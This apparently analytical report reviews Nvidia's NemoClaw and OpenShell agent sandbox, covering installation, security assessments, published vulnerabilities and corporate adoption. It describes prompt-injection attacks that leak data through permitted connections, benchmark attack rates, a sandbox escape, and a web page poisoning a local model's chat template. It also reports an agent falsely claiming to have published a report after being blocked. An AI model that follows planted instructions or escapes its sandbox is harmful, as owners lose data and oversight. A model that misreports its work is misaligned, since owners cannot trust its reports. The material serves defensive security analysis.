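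Nvidia also widened the network policy. Conway's sandbox initially allowed only two download sites, but by late April Sehgal's also allowed Hugging Face, Homebrew, Brave's search service and Telegram. A weather site would still need the owner's approval, which will keep annoying people who expect an assistant to look things up freely.

Developers also complained about depending on Nvidia for more than the model. Morishige had to obtain an Nvidia key even though the model ran locally, and Conway found that the Telegram connection required one too. In *Nemoclaw won't install NIMs on DGX Spark*, another user chose a local model, but the installer switched to Nvidia's cloud at the end. For someone who wanted a local model for privacy, this is worse than a failed installation. Nvidia seems to have dropped the key requirement fairly soon, since Sehgal's list of what the wizard asked for in April,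 with a local model and Telegram, includes no Nvidia key.

### The "one command" claim

Reviewers' experience with NemoClaw differed from Nvidia's description of it. In the launch post *Introducing NVIDIA NemoClaw*, the company promised safer assistants "with a single command". It went further at the end of April in *Which Tool Gives You a Running Sandboxed OpenClaw Agent* (2026), saying that NemoClaw started an agent "without any pre-configuration" and that users needed no knowledge of Docker.

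| Tester and machine | Work besides the install command | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Morishige, DGX Spark | Separate installation of OpenShell and NemoClaw, a setup script for the machine, an Nvidia key, a seven-step wizard | About 17 minutes |
| ai-field-notes, DGX Spark | Changes to Docker and Ollama, freeing a port, the wizard | 28 minutes for the wizard |
| Raina, Ubuntu virtual machine | Docker installed beforehand | About 8 minutes |
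| Raina, MacBook Pro | Apple's developer tools and a container program installed beforehand | 14 minutes |
| JetsonHacks, Jetson Orin | Changes to the system and a rebuilt OpenShell image | Not given |

The times leave out much of the preparation. Morishige already had Docker, Node.js and Ollama, and Nvidia's full instructions for the DGX Spark had 14 steps. Sehgal first spent an hour turning the documentation into notes for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so it could guide the installation and warn of known faults. By comparison, Raina had plain OpenClaw running in about five minutes.

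One of the preparatory steps also weakened security. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a sandbox can't reach it. Morishige and Sehgal both made it listen on every network interface, which also let other machines on the same network reach it. Sehgal pointed this out and suggested a narrower setting for untrusted networks. A newcomer copying the commands could easily miss the warning and, while sandboxing the agent, leave the model server more exposed than before.

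Raina came closest to the advertised experience, using a standard Linux system with Docker already installed. Nvidia has since added the Docker installation and the express option, which bring the setup closer to what it advertised. *NemoClaw practical guide for secure OpenClaw operations in 2026* still recommends plain OpenClaw for throwaway demonstrations, though, because it is simpler and faster. Nvidia now also publishes instructions for an AI assistant to install NemoClaw. Under these instructions, the assistant asks which agent the user wants, asks permission to check the hardware on Linux, and confirms at the end that the new agent responds.

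## Security analysts' assessments of the design

Security analysts generally approved of the way NemoClaw confines an agent, but most of them doubted that confinement was enough. Their main criticism, like the objection on Hacker News, was that an agent can do harm with access its owner gave it on purpose. They developed this criticism by comparing NemoClaw with lists of known threats and, in a few cases, by attacking it.

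### Rules outside the agent's control

Unlike OpenClaw's own safeguards, OpenShell's policy is out of the agent's reach. Oliver Simonnet wrote in *The Limits of Agentic AI Security*, published by the security company CultureAI on 10 April 2026, that this separation prevents the agent from changing or bypassing its own restrictions. Nvidia (2026) made the same claim in June: "Even a prompt-injected agent cannot relax its own policy." Unless NemoClaw's own code has a flaw, a hijacked agent can do only what the policy already allows, so the owner can estimate in advance how bad an attack could be.

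Refusal by default also limits the damage. Nvidia's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* describes it as the starting point for four of NemoClaw's layers and warns that each control the owner loosens changes the risk. If the owner forgets an entry on a list of permitted addresses, a harmless site stays blocked, whereas a list of forbidden addresses has to name every server an attacker might set up, and one omission lets data out.

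In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested OpenShell 0.1.2, without NemoClaw, under two policies. They gave an agent six tasks containing planted instructions and two harmless tasks, and ran each task twice under each policy. Under a permissive policy, 10 of the 12 attack runs ended in harm, such as a leaked secret or an altered file. Under a policy that denied network access and let the agent write only its task output, none did. But the agent completed only two of the four harmless runs under that policy, because the other two required it to upload a report. The sample is tiny, but the method is sound because Singh and Srinivasa examined the files and the data that arrived instead of trusting the log of blocked requests.

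Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach is a more limited strength. A stolen key works from anywhere until its owner cancels it. If the key stays outside the sandbox, an attacker who hijacks the agent can't steal it, but can still run up a bill by sending requests through OpenShell. This protects the keys for cloud models, but other credentials may still be inside the sandbox. Pearl (2026), in *Thinking Outside The Box*, a report for the AI security company Lasso Security, found OpenClaw's own credentials and some API keys stored there as plain text in April. Simonnet makes a broader criticism, pointing out that NemoClaw does nothing to reduce the account access an owner gives an agent.

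### What the rules cannot judge

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, released a draft note on NemoClaw on 27 March 2026, eleven days after the launch. The note maps NemoClaw against a seven-layer threat framework. One gap the Alliance identified is that NemoClaw does not verify the intent behind an action. The mapping can show that a control is missing, but not how often that would matter in practice.

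Simonnet seems to disagree, since he lists "intent verification" among NemoClaw's controls. The term is probably a generous name for policy enforcement, because he describes a check of each planned action against the policy. A policy that lets an assistant send email allows bad messages as well as good ones. Simonnet accepts this limit when he writes that no sandbox will stop an agent that a well-written email has persuaded to do something harmful within its permissions.

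He therefore considers prompt injection unsolved, and cites tests by the password manager company 1Password in which all eight models committed critical failures in every run across 30 scenarios. The models recognised phishing pages almost perfectly when asked directly, but still entered real credentials into such pages when working as agents.

Simonnet credits NemoClaw with limiting the damage from untrusted add-ons, known as skills, but it does not review them or require their makers to sign them. Users still have to decide which skills to trust.

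Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, place these gaps within a general theory. They argue that a secure agent should carry out what its user meant, just as a compiler must preserve the meaning of source code when translating it into machine instructions. They derive four properties that such an agent needs and assess how far existing products provide them.

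| Property | What it requires | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | An add-on does only what it advertises | Partial |
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from the user | None |
| Data flow integrity | Sensitive data does not reach unauthorised destinations | None |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant planted text does not change the agent's decisions | None |

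They state judgment integrity as the equation J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, and J is the resulting decision. δ is an addition to the material that should not change the decision, such as a sentence in a scientific paper praising the paper itself. If an agent reviewing the paper gives it a higher score because of that sentence, the property fails, even if the agent has not obeyed a planted command or contacted a forbidden address.

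Qu and colleagues rate NemoClaw "none" for data flow because it neither marks sensitive data when the agent reads it nor follows such marks into outgoing messages. OpenShell does stop data from going to unlisted addresses, but this does not meet their requirement. They based their paper on NemoClaw's design and did not attack the software.

*NVIDIA NemoClaw Agent Security Risks*, by Adversa AI, another security company, gives NemoClaw 4 points out of 15 for its defences, including 2 for isolation and none for checking the agent's inputs or outputs. Adversa also observes that human approval covers only network destinations. Inside the sandbox, the agent can run commands, install packages and schedule background tasks without approval. These observations are more useful than the scores, which are hard to interpret. For example, several of Adversa's ratings are 5 on a scale that ends at 4.

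### Lasso's finding and Nvidia's reply

In April 2026 Lasso Security showed that a manipulated agent inside NemoClaw could still leak data through connections its policy allowed. Noy Pearl, who wrote Lasso's report, called the setup the default configuration, but Lasso had first made four manual changes to the alpha software, including additions to the policy. According to Pearl, three of the changes fixed gaps that Nvidia closed in later versions, and the fourth made the setup match a typical developer's machine.

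Lasso reported the problem to Nvidia before publishing. Nvidia replied that the scenarios fell outside its vulnerability disclosure programme. Pearl quotes Nvidia as saying that NemoClaw uses OpenShell "specifically for scenarios like the one described" and provides sandboxes "to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". Pearl countered that NemoClaw had not limited the impact of these attacks, and that even users who allowed only the connections needed for everyday programming could have their credentials stolen and their code altered.

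Nvidia and Lasso do not seem to disagree about what the software did. Pearl accepted that OpenShell had enforced its rules correctly, writing that "the sandbox behaved exactly as configured". TechTalks' *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent* presents this as Nvidia's reason for rejecting the report, but the phrase is Lasso's. Pearl meant it as a criticism, because a correctly enforced policy can still let data out. Pearl told TechTalks that the defence was "fine" for an ordinary, predictable program but fails for an agent whose behaviour depends on everything it reads.

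Pearl also told TechTalks that NemoClaw and OpenShell were unusual in shipping with any sandbox. Without one, Pearl said, the same kind of attack could spread to the owner's files, login keys and browser cookies. This supports part of Nvidia's reply. The sandbox limited the impact on the rest of the computer but did not protect the data inside the sandbox, and Nvidia's phrase "limit the impact" could refer to either.

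Nvidia's position is reasonable for a disclosure programme, which exists mainly to find ways around a product's controls. A programme that treated every misuse of a permitted connection as a flaw would be hard to run. TechTalks puts much of the burden of preventing such misuse on the people who build systems around agents, who should assume that the model will sometimes be manipulated. Pearl thinks vendors share the responsibility and should say clearly what their sandboxes do not stop. Nvidia already does some of this in its documentation, which warns about allowed addresses.

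However, Nvidia also chose which connections a new user starts with. At the end of April these included GitHub, ClawHub, npm and Telegram, according to Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). "As configured" is a weaker excuse for these defaults, because an owner who keeps them is relying on Nvidia's judgement, while one who adds a risky site has at least had a chance to consider it.

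### Academic tests of NemoClaw

Many academic evaluations of similar agents, such as *LivePI* (2026), tested OpenClaw rather than NemoClaw. Two research groups included NemoClaw in their tests, and both found that attacks on it succeeded about half the time. Both groups have members affiliated with Nvidia, which makes bias against the product less likely.

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, wrote 406 attack tasks and ran them on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with added defences, using five language models with each agent. For many of the tasks, they placed marked fake credentials in the agent's workspace and looked for the marks in nine places, including its replies, its memory and its outgoing messages. For others, they checked whether text in a document had changed the agent's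 decision or action. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 51.7% on NemoClaw. Niu and colleagues concluded that coarse sandboxing like NemoClaw's contributes little to security.

This conclusion is fair for the attacks they ran, but those attacks did little to test how well NemoClaw protects files outside the agent's workspace or stops data from reaching an unlisted server. The fake credentials were already in the workspace, where the agent was allowed to read them, and revealing one in a reply to the user could count as a leak. The Google services were simulated on the same machine, so messages sent through them produced no real network traffic for OpenShell to block. Niu and colleagues also credit NemoClaw with only one addition to OpenClaw, the separation of its gateway and its tools into different user accounts.

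The choice of model made a much larger difference. On NemoClaw, attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.7% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model made no difference to attacks using malicious plugins, whose code runs directly in OpenClaw's main process. These attacks succeeded every time on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw because the plugin code never passes through the model. They always failed on SeClaw, which does not load such plugins, but its users cannot use legitimate ones either.

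In October, *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from NemoClaw. The researchers measured how often outside content could plant lasting instructions in an agent's own files, how often an agent acted on harmful instructions already there, and how often it completed the user's legitimate task. NemoClaw did not work with Google's Gemini in their setup, so the figures below exclude Gemini for all three agents and average the other three models.

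| Average over GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that planted instructions | 69.3% | 56.2% | 11.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed in those tests | 77.1% | 74.0% | 48.4% |
| Attacks that used instructions already planted | 68.2% | 50.9% | 9.6% |
| Legitimate tasks completed in those tests | 70.9% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

In the tests with instructions already planted, NemoClaw's attack rate and task completion rate were both about 17 points lower than OpenClaw's. An agent that gets less done will also carry out fewer attacks, so some of the apparent protection may be lost usefulness. The results for individual models are consistent with this. With GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, attacks fell by about 25 points and completed tasks by about 21, while with Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks hardly fell. The planting tests are better evidence for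 NemoClaw, because attacks fell by 13 points and completed tasks by only 3.

SeClaw had much lower attack rates but completed considerably fewer tasks. SaFo Lab, the research group that released Li and colleagues' benchmark, also makes SeClaw. Niu and colleagues found a smaller advantage for it, with an average attack rate of 34.9%. Developers have since released newer models, which may be harder to mislead, so the rates in both papers are better for comparing the agents than for predicting attack rates today.

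### Remedies and their costs

Several critics sell the kind of protection they recommend. Simonnet ends by offering a CultureAI risk assessment, Lasso sells security for companies' use of AI, and Adversa makes SecureClaw, a security add-on for OpenClaw. Backslash Security calls NemoClaw "not built for production", as Nvidia did in the spring, and then recommends its own platform. These interests are a reason for caution about how much extra protection a customer needs. They don't undermine the main criticism, which Qu and colleagues reached in a different way and which Nvidia partly concedes in its documentation.

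Pearl favors checking outgoing data against the user's request. In the version TechTalks describes, a fast set of rules first tracks which sensitive files the agent has read and blocks their contents from going to an unfamiliar server. If the rules cannot decide, a second model sees only the user's original request and the outgoing data, and judges whether the data fits the request. The check happens only when data is about to leave the sandbox, so work inside it would run at full speed. Pearl considers this the right place for a delay because an owner can restore a damaged file from a backup but cannot recall data that has left.

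Singh and Srinivasa's experiments suggest that such checks are hard to get right. In one configuration, they combined OpenShell with a scanner, a model acting as judge, and a program of their own that forwarded approved requests. The agent could upload its reports again, but secrets also leaked in two of the seven attack runs with usable results. Those two requests never reached the judge, because the scanner passed on only requests it flagged as suspicious and had flagged neither.

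During the experiment, 18 requests reached the judge, and in 12 cases it hit its 256-token limit before giving a readable answer. The system blocked those 12 requests as a precaution. When Singh and Srinivasa replayed all 18 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the judge answered every time, but each check required more computation.

They then tried a much stricter rule that allowed only an exact, pre-approved message. It stopped both attacks but rejected both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break in an unexpected form. After each of the four refusals, the agent falsely claimed to have published the report, so an owner who trusted it would not have known that anything was wrong. A more tolerant version let the legitimate uploads through and still stopped the attacks, but it worked only for one fixed message to one destination. An assistant that writes varied emails would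 need something far more flexible.

Stricter separation of instructions from data would address the problem earlier. Simonnet recommends that an agent with little authority read outside content and a separate agent carry out approved actions. Singh and Srinivasa cite figures showing that CaMeL, a research system that plans its actions from the user's request alone, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But Qu and colleagues warn that the approach works much less well when the next step depends on what the agent reads, and that tracking sensitive data requires someone to write rules for each tool. Writing those rules would be impractical for many OpenClaw users because ClawHub has thousands of skills.

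Human approval is simpler, and Simonnet wants it for every action that changes something, but the prompts interrupt users. TechTalks reports that people who receive too many prompts tend to turn them off. Approvals given out of habit also offer no protection. Adversa AI suggests making approvals of network addresses expire on a schedule, whereas Nvidia lets them survive restarts. Requiring approval only for actions that the owner cannot undo, such as sending data to a new recipient, would probably be a better compromise than asking about everything.

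Locking the agent's configuration would stop an attacker from planting instructions that persist between sessions. Pearl told TechTalks that this would make the agent safer but slower and clunkier to use, because many owners want an agent that can revise its own instructions as it learns their preferences. In June, Nvidia still listed a locked configuration folder among the controls that an agent could not change, but it later switched to a folder that is writable by default, which gave up that protection in the default setup.

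## Reported vulnerabilities and Nvidia's fixes

In April 2026, Lasso reported that an agent could leak data through permitted connections, and Nvidia declined to treat this as a vulnerability. The sandbox had worked as intended. That same month, Nvidia did publish a CVE for another case in which planted text could make an agent leak secrets. There, NemoClaw had let through data that should never have reached the agent.

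CVEs mainly record coding flaws, which make software behave in ways its makers did not intend. The makers can usually patch these flaws. A design limit remains even when the software works as intended, and removing it requires a different design or giving up something users want. The number of CVEs therefore does not show whether NemoClaw's design is good or whether an agent can safely read its owner's email.

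### The two flaws published in April

Nvidia published its first two NemoClaw vulnerabilities on 28 April. The more serious was CVE-2026-24222, which Tenable's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) lists at 8.6 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. When NemoClaw created a sandbox, it did not properly restrict access to the host computer's environment variables, which often include passwords or keys. An attacker could plant text that made the agent read these variables and send them out. Nvidia could not patch the agent's tendency to obey such text, but it could block the agent's access to the variables.

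CVE-2026-24231 was a gap in how NemoClaw checked the addresses of model services. The check was meant to stop a crafted address from directing NemoClaw to an internal service, but it missed one range of special addresses. To exploit the gap, an attacker had to get such an address into a blueprint or an installation command. *CVE-2026-24231* (2026) rates the vulnerability 6.3, and the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) rates it 5.9, both of which are medium severity.

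The UAE advisory, dated 4 May, recommends updating but lists two minimum versions, 0.0.13 and 0.0.18, without indicating which flaw each one fixes. Version 0.0.13 fixed only the address check, so users needed 0.0.18 for both fixes. Nvidia credits two outsiders with finding the flaws, Colin McDonough for the first and Avi Lumelsky of the security company Oligo for the second.

### The August bulletin

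Nvidia's second, much longer bulletin, on 25 August, covered 18 vulnerabilities, two of them rated 9.9, according to Security NEXT's Japanese news report *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). The individual records also total 18. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Nemo*, a list of vulnerabilities in NemoClaw and Nvidia's similarly named products, has 12 for NemoClaw from that day, and OpenShell has six more. Two of the 18 are critical, 12 are high severity and four are medium.

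Both critical flaws were in OpenShell. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), from Croatia's national computer security team, describes one of them as a sandbox escape. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) classifies the cause as an uncontrolled search path, meaning that a program looks for something it needs where an attacker can put a substitute. Analysts had praised NemoClaw because a hijacked agent cannot loosen its own policy, but an agent that can leave the sandbox does not need to loosen it.

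The other critical flaw, CVE-2026-65083, was in the interface OpenShell uses to create sandboxes. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) attributes it to an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. The April address check had failed for much the same reason. OpenShell's network policy avoids this weakness by refusing by default, but Nvidia had apparently not taken the same approach everywhere.

The 9.9 scores are based on an attacker who already has some limited access. An attacker who has hijacked a sandboxed agent may well have that access, and OpenShell exists to contain such agents.

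Two other OpenShell flaws received high severity ratings. One, rated 8.8, let a malicious gateway run operating system commands, though CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65091* (2026) indicates that a user had to take some action first. The other, rated 8.5, was a way around the limits on what an agent may do at a permitted address, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026).

Four of NemoClaw's own 12 flaws were command injections, in which software treats data as a command and runs it. They affected the Telegram connection, the command-line interface, the status and log commands, and the component that manages Nvidia's packaged models. Three more concerned installation and deployment. In two, NemoClaw downloaded code without checking whether it had been altered, and in the third it did not properly check a security certificate. These are awkward mistakes in a package Nvidia promotes for its one-command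 installation, although stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw InstaExec* (2026) rates attacking the installation process as difficult. The remaining five were weak authentication for remote access, two ways of exposing sensitive information, an injection flaw in the migration command, and an unprotected model server.

The next day, the Canadian government's cyber security agency, the Cyber Centre, issued *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), which encourages administrators to update NemoClaw and OpenShell, and separately the DGX Spark. Agencies issue such notices routinely, so the Canadian and UAE advisories are not evidence that many organisations in either country used NemoClaw.

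### The unprotected model server

The model server flaw, CVE-2026-65105, received most of the press coverage. Researchers at Oasis Security, a company that secures the accounts and keys of software agents, disclosed it on the day of the bulletin. It affected people who ran their model locally with Ollama.

As Itach and Luz explain in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (2026), NemoClaw made Ollama listen on every network interface so that the sandboxed agent could reach it. Ollama requires no password and relies on two checks to reject requests from web pages, but it skips one when it is set to accept connections from other computers. A malicious page could get past the other check with DNS rebinding, a long-established browser technique, and the computer's owner only had to visit the page. Other devices on the same network could reach Ollama directly.

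Itach and Luz used this access to add a hidden instruction to the model's chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model receives. This inserted the instruction into every later conversation. OpenClaw's own instructions did not override it, and the model's name and size looked the same. In their demonstration, the agent answered a question normally before someone opened the malicious page, and included the researchers' marker in its answer afterward. They say a real attacker could make the agent write insecure code or send files out. That seems plausible, but the marker alone does not show how reliably an agent would follow more harmful instructions.

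NemoClaw's installer displayed a message saying that it was using Ollama on "localhost", a computer's name for itself. This was true but misleading, because Ollama could also be reached from elsewhere. Sehgal had already warned in April about exposing Ollama in this way, and Ollama's developers had responded to a similar disclosure in 2024 by adding the check that NemoClaw's setting disabled.

In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), Randolph Barr, chief information security officer at the security company Cequence, placed the risk in "the plumbing around" the model. He argued that sandboxing an agent achieves little if any browser tab can reach what the agent is built on. This is a fair criticism of the vulnerable setup but goes too far as a judgement on sandboxing. Itach and Luz say that OpenShell still provides "meaningful containment" by limiting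 what a compromised agent can do to the host computer.

Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software testing company Black Duck, said that "local" describes where a model runs, while "private" describes who can reach it. Nvidia had promoted local models partly for privacy, but this flaw shows that running a model at home does not guarantee privacy.

Luz, Oasis's head of research, argued in Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw* (2026) that the damage an AI system can do depends on "its authorizations, not its isolation". Oasis sells products for managing such authorisations, but Simonnet had made much the same criticism of NemoClaw in April, and patching the model server did not address it.

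### Conflicting version numbers and the Windows delay

Nvidia and Oasis differ on when Nvidia fixed the model server flaw. Nvidia lists Linux versions up to and including 0.0.25 as affected, but identifies a code change associated with 0.0.25 as the fix. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) therefore advises administrators to check that their copy contains the change rather than rely on the version number. Luz said in The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) that version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux.

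Nvidia may have made a partial fix first and completed it ten versions later, but neither company has explained why their accounts differ. Nvidia's record lists only Linux, although Luz said Oasis had tested the full attack on a Mac. Mac and Linux users with version 0.0.35 or later have the fix by either company's account.

Nvidia and Oasis also describe the harm differently. Nvidia lists information disclosure and denial of service, but not tampering, which was the main part of Oasis's demonstration. Nvidia's score of 8.1 is for an attacker on a nearby network who needs no action from the user, so it seems to measure direct exposure to other devices and reflects little of the danger from a malicious web page.

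Luz said there was no fix for Windows. Version 0.0.34 had instead added a Windows installation that came with a warning. The Hacker News traced the difference to how the sandbox reaches Ollama on each system. On Macs and ordinary Linux machines, NemoClaw now keeps Ollama private, behind a proxy that requires a secret token. When Ollama runs inside WSL2, the Linux layer in Windows, Docker Desktop gives the sandbox a route to the private address. But when Ollama runs on Windows itself, NemoClaw still opens it on every network interface, without authentication, so that the sandbox can connect.

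The delay on Windows therefore seems to have come from a networking problem that Nvidia had solved for the other setups. Hogue-Spears told SiliconANGLE that NemoClaw's current design rejects an exposed Ollama on "covered topologies", which is consistent with an exception for Windows. Users can also recreate the exposure by following Ollama's NemoClaw instructions, which recommend the open setting inside WSL2 or a container.

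### How quickly Nvidia fixed and disclosed the flaws

The published version ranges suggest that most of the August flaws were old by the time Nvidia announced them.

| Flaw | CVSS score | Last version listed as affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw: Telegram connection | 7.8 | 0.0.1 | stack.watch |
| NemoClaw: exposed credentials | 5.6 | 0.0.1 | stack.watch |
| NemoClaw: remote-access helper | 8.1 | 0.0.4 | stack.watch |
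| NemoClaw: management of packaged models | 7.8 | 0.0.17 | stack.watch |
| NemoClaw: migration command | 7.0 | 0.0.17 | stack.watch |
| NemoClaw: installation process | 8.1 | 0.0.21 | stack.watch |
| NemoClaw: model server | 8.1 | 0.0.25 (Luz: fixed in 0.0.35) | eSecurity Planet |
| OpenShell: sandbox escape | 9.9 | 0.0.33 | Lutra Security |
| OpenShell: sandbox creation | 9.9 | 0.0.33 | Lutra Security |

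Cam was using NemoClaw 0.0.29 at the end of April. If Nvidia's version ranges are right, the company had fixed all seven NemoClaw flaws in the table by then, within about six weeks of the launch. It published the flaws almost four months later. If Luz's account is right, the model server fix came after the end of April, but the timing of the other six doesn't change.

Nvidia therefore did better at fixing flaws than at telling users about them. Vendors often delay publication so people can update before attackers learn the details, but this helps only those who update without a specific warning. A user who followed the April advice and stopped at version 0.0.18 would have avoided five of the seven NemoClaw flaws in the table. That user would still have had the installation and model server flaws, and nobody outside Nvidia could easily have explained why another update mattered.

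The delay is harder to judge for the two critical OpenShell flaws. Nvidia reserved their CVE numbers on 21 July, five weeks before publication. Companies sometimes reserve numbers in batches, so the date does not show when Nvidia learned of the flaws or fixed them.

Nvidia and Oasis also seem to have loosely coordinated the timing of the August disclosure. Oasis had reported its findings to Nvidia in advance, but Expert Insights wrote on 25 August that Nvidia had not published a bulletin and that Oasis's research named no patched version. Nvidia published the bulletin later that day.

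### Known attacks and later bulletins

No one appears to have reported a real attack using any of these flaws. By 25 August, neither The Hacker News nor *AI Security Incident Case*, from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, had found reports of attackers exploiting the model server flaw. Cybersecurity Help's *Exposure of Sensitive System Information to an Unauthorized Control Sphere* (2026) listed no public exploit for the more serious April flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) listed an estimated chance of exploitation below 1% for one of the critical OpenShell flaws, and noted that the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

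These checks were made within days of disclosure, so they are weak evidence about what happened in the autumn. Some attacks would also be hard to notice. Luz described a poisoned model as "an integrity problem that's very hard to detect", and an owner whose agent gave slightly worse advice would have little reason to suspect an attack. But attackers may have had little interest in software with an unknown and possibly small number of users.

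Nvidia does not seem to have published another NemoClaw bulletin by late November. The site stack.watch lists bulletins for NeMo Speech on 22 September, NeMo Agent Toolkit on 27 October and NeMo Export-Deploy on 10 November. These are separate products with similar names, and the 10.0 rating in the October bulletin does not apply to NemoClaw. A bulletin on OpenShell alone might not appear in that list.

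### Careless engineering or ordinary scrutiny

The reported flaws give some support to the view that Nvidia built NemoClaw carelessly. Six of the 18 August flaws are command injections, including two in OpenShell, and others involve missing authentication or unchecked downloads. Programmers have known how to avoid these mistakes for decades. The mistakes are more serious in NemoClaw than in most early software because people install it specifically to make an agent safer.

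NemoClaw may also simply have received the scrutiny expected of open-source alpha software. Anyone could inspect the code, and Nvidia had warned against using it in production. Most of the known ranges of affected versions end within the first few weeks, which suggests that Nvidia was fixing mistakes quickly.

Nvidia's other products also had many reported flaws in 2026. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports 14 in versions up to 1.9 of a server management tool, including a hard-coded password rated 9.8 for severity. Stack.watch counts 41 Nvidia vulnerabilities for 2026, 14 of them in NemoClaw. The other 27 are still far more than the ten it counts for all of 2025. These comparisons suggest that NemoClaw was not unusually bad for an Nvidia product, although they could also mean that Nvidia is careless across its products.

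Nvidia most likely rushed the first versions and then repaired them fairly quickly. Code written after August would be the best test of this. If command injections and missing authentication keep appearing in it, the problem is Nvidia's engineering practice and not just the hurried launch. The lack of a new bulletin in the autumn is encouraging, but it could also mean that fewer people were looking for flaws, or that Nvidia was again fixing them months before announcing them.

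At the end of August, Nvidia credited outside finders for only one of the 18 August flaws, the model server flaw, naming Luz and Markus Halvorsen. If Nvidia's own staff found the other 17, the long bulletin may reflect a thorough internal review, which would count in the company's favour. But some finders may have wanted no credit, or Nvidia may not have updated its list yet. An independent audit of a current release would be better evidence of NemoClaw's security than any of these counts, which depend heavily on how many people are looking for flaws.

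## Company partnerships and enterprise use

Dozens of companies worked with some part of Nvidia's agent software in 2026, according to their own announcements or Nvidia's. More of these announcements are about OpenShell than NemoClaw, and none shows a company relying on NemoClaw for everyday work.

Reports of companies' involvement with NemoClaw are hard to compare because they describe very different commitments. A company may hold talks with Nvidia, announce a partnership, build Nvidia's software into its own product, try it in a pilot, or run it in production, where real work depends on it. Only production use is good evidence that a company found the software reliable. Nvidia often writes that a company is "using" its software or has "adopted" it without making clear which of these it means.

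### The five companies named before the launch

Five days before the launch, Ars Technica's *Nvidia is reportedly planning its own open source OpenClaw competitor* (2026) summarised a Wired report that Nvidia had been pitching NemoClaw to other companies. Wired cited people familiar with Nvidia's plans, and said Nvidia was in talks with Salesforce, Cisco, Google, Adobe and CrowdStrike. It was unclear what those companies would gain. Ars Technica also expected NemoClaw to compete directly with OpenClaw, but NemoClaw turned out to install OpenClaw.

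The security company CrowdStrike followed up first. On launch day, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a design that builds protection from its Falcon security platform into OpenShell. The work seems to have taken a long time. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Starts OpenShell Work and Plans NVIDIA Sentry Link* (2026), CrowdStrike said in October that it had started connecting its Falcon Guardian product to OpenShell. It also planned a connection to Sentry, an Nvidia product due in early 2027, but gave no delivery date.

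Barkley (2026) wrote for Nvidia in November, in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, that Nvidia and Google were connecting OpenShell to Agent Substrate, an open-source system that Google started for running large numbers of agents. In December Nvidia named Cisco among the security companies whose AI models had run faster on its Groq 3 LPX hardware, a separate product from NemoClaw and OpenShell.

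Nvidia's June list of companies working with NemoClaw or OpenShell does not include Salesforce or Adobe, and neither does its December list of ten OpenShell adopters. The two companies may have made agreements over other Nvidia software, which those lists would not show. None of the five companies in Wired's report was among the NemoClaw users Nvidia named in June.

### Products built on NemoClaw and OpenShell

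Nvidia published its most detailed list of corporate users at its Taipei conference on 1 June, naming 11 companies as among the first to build "autonomous AI engineers" with NemoClaw (Nvidia, 2026). Siemens, Synopsys, Cadence and Dassault Systèmes are large suppliers of engineering software. The other seven are smaller: PhysicsX, Synera, nTop, Luminary, Flexcompute, P-1 AI and Neural Concept. The agents were meant to take over simulation and design checks that take engineers days or weeks.

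Nvidia described the work of only the four large suppliers. Dassault was using NemoClaw and OpenShell to turn its agent platform into a product, and Siemens was integrating both into an agent for designing chips and circuit boards. Nvidia said only that Synopsys was "working with NVIDIA" on agents for chip design, which leaves its role unclear. Cadence was using OpenShell to secure ChipStack, its agent for designing and checking chips, but Nvidia did not explain what NemoClaw added.

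The only measured result on Nvidia's product page for NemoClaw also comes from Cadence. In late November, Nvidia wrote there that Cadence had cut one stage of checking a chip's logic "from weeks to hours". In June, Nvidia had used nearly the same words to describe what all 11 companies could hope to achieve. The page doesn't include a baseline time, the number of designs or an error rate. Most of any time saved probably comes from the agent that does the checking, not from the sandbox.

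Several other companies were using OpenShell without NemoClaw. SAP was embedding it in a tool for building business agents, and ServiceNow had used it to secure a desktop agent called Project Arc. Microsoft was working with Nvidia on running agents safely in Windows. Canonical planned to package OpenShell for Ubuntu, its version of Linux, and Red Hat, another Linux company, was integrating OpenShell into its AI platform. OpenShell may have attracted more partners because large software companies often have their own agents, and they need a way to enforce limits on those agents more than they need a package that installs OpenClaw.

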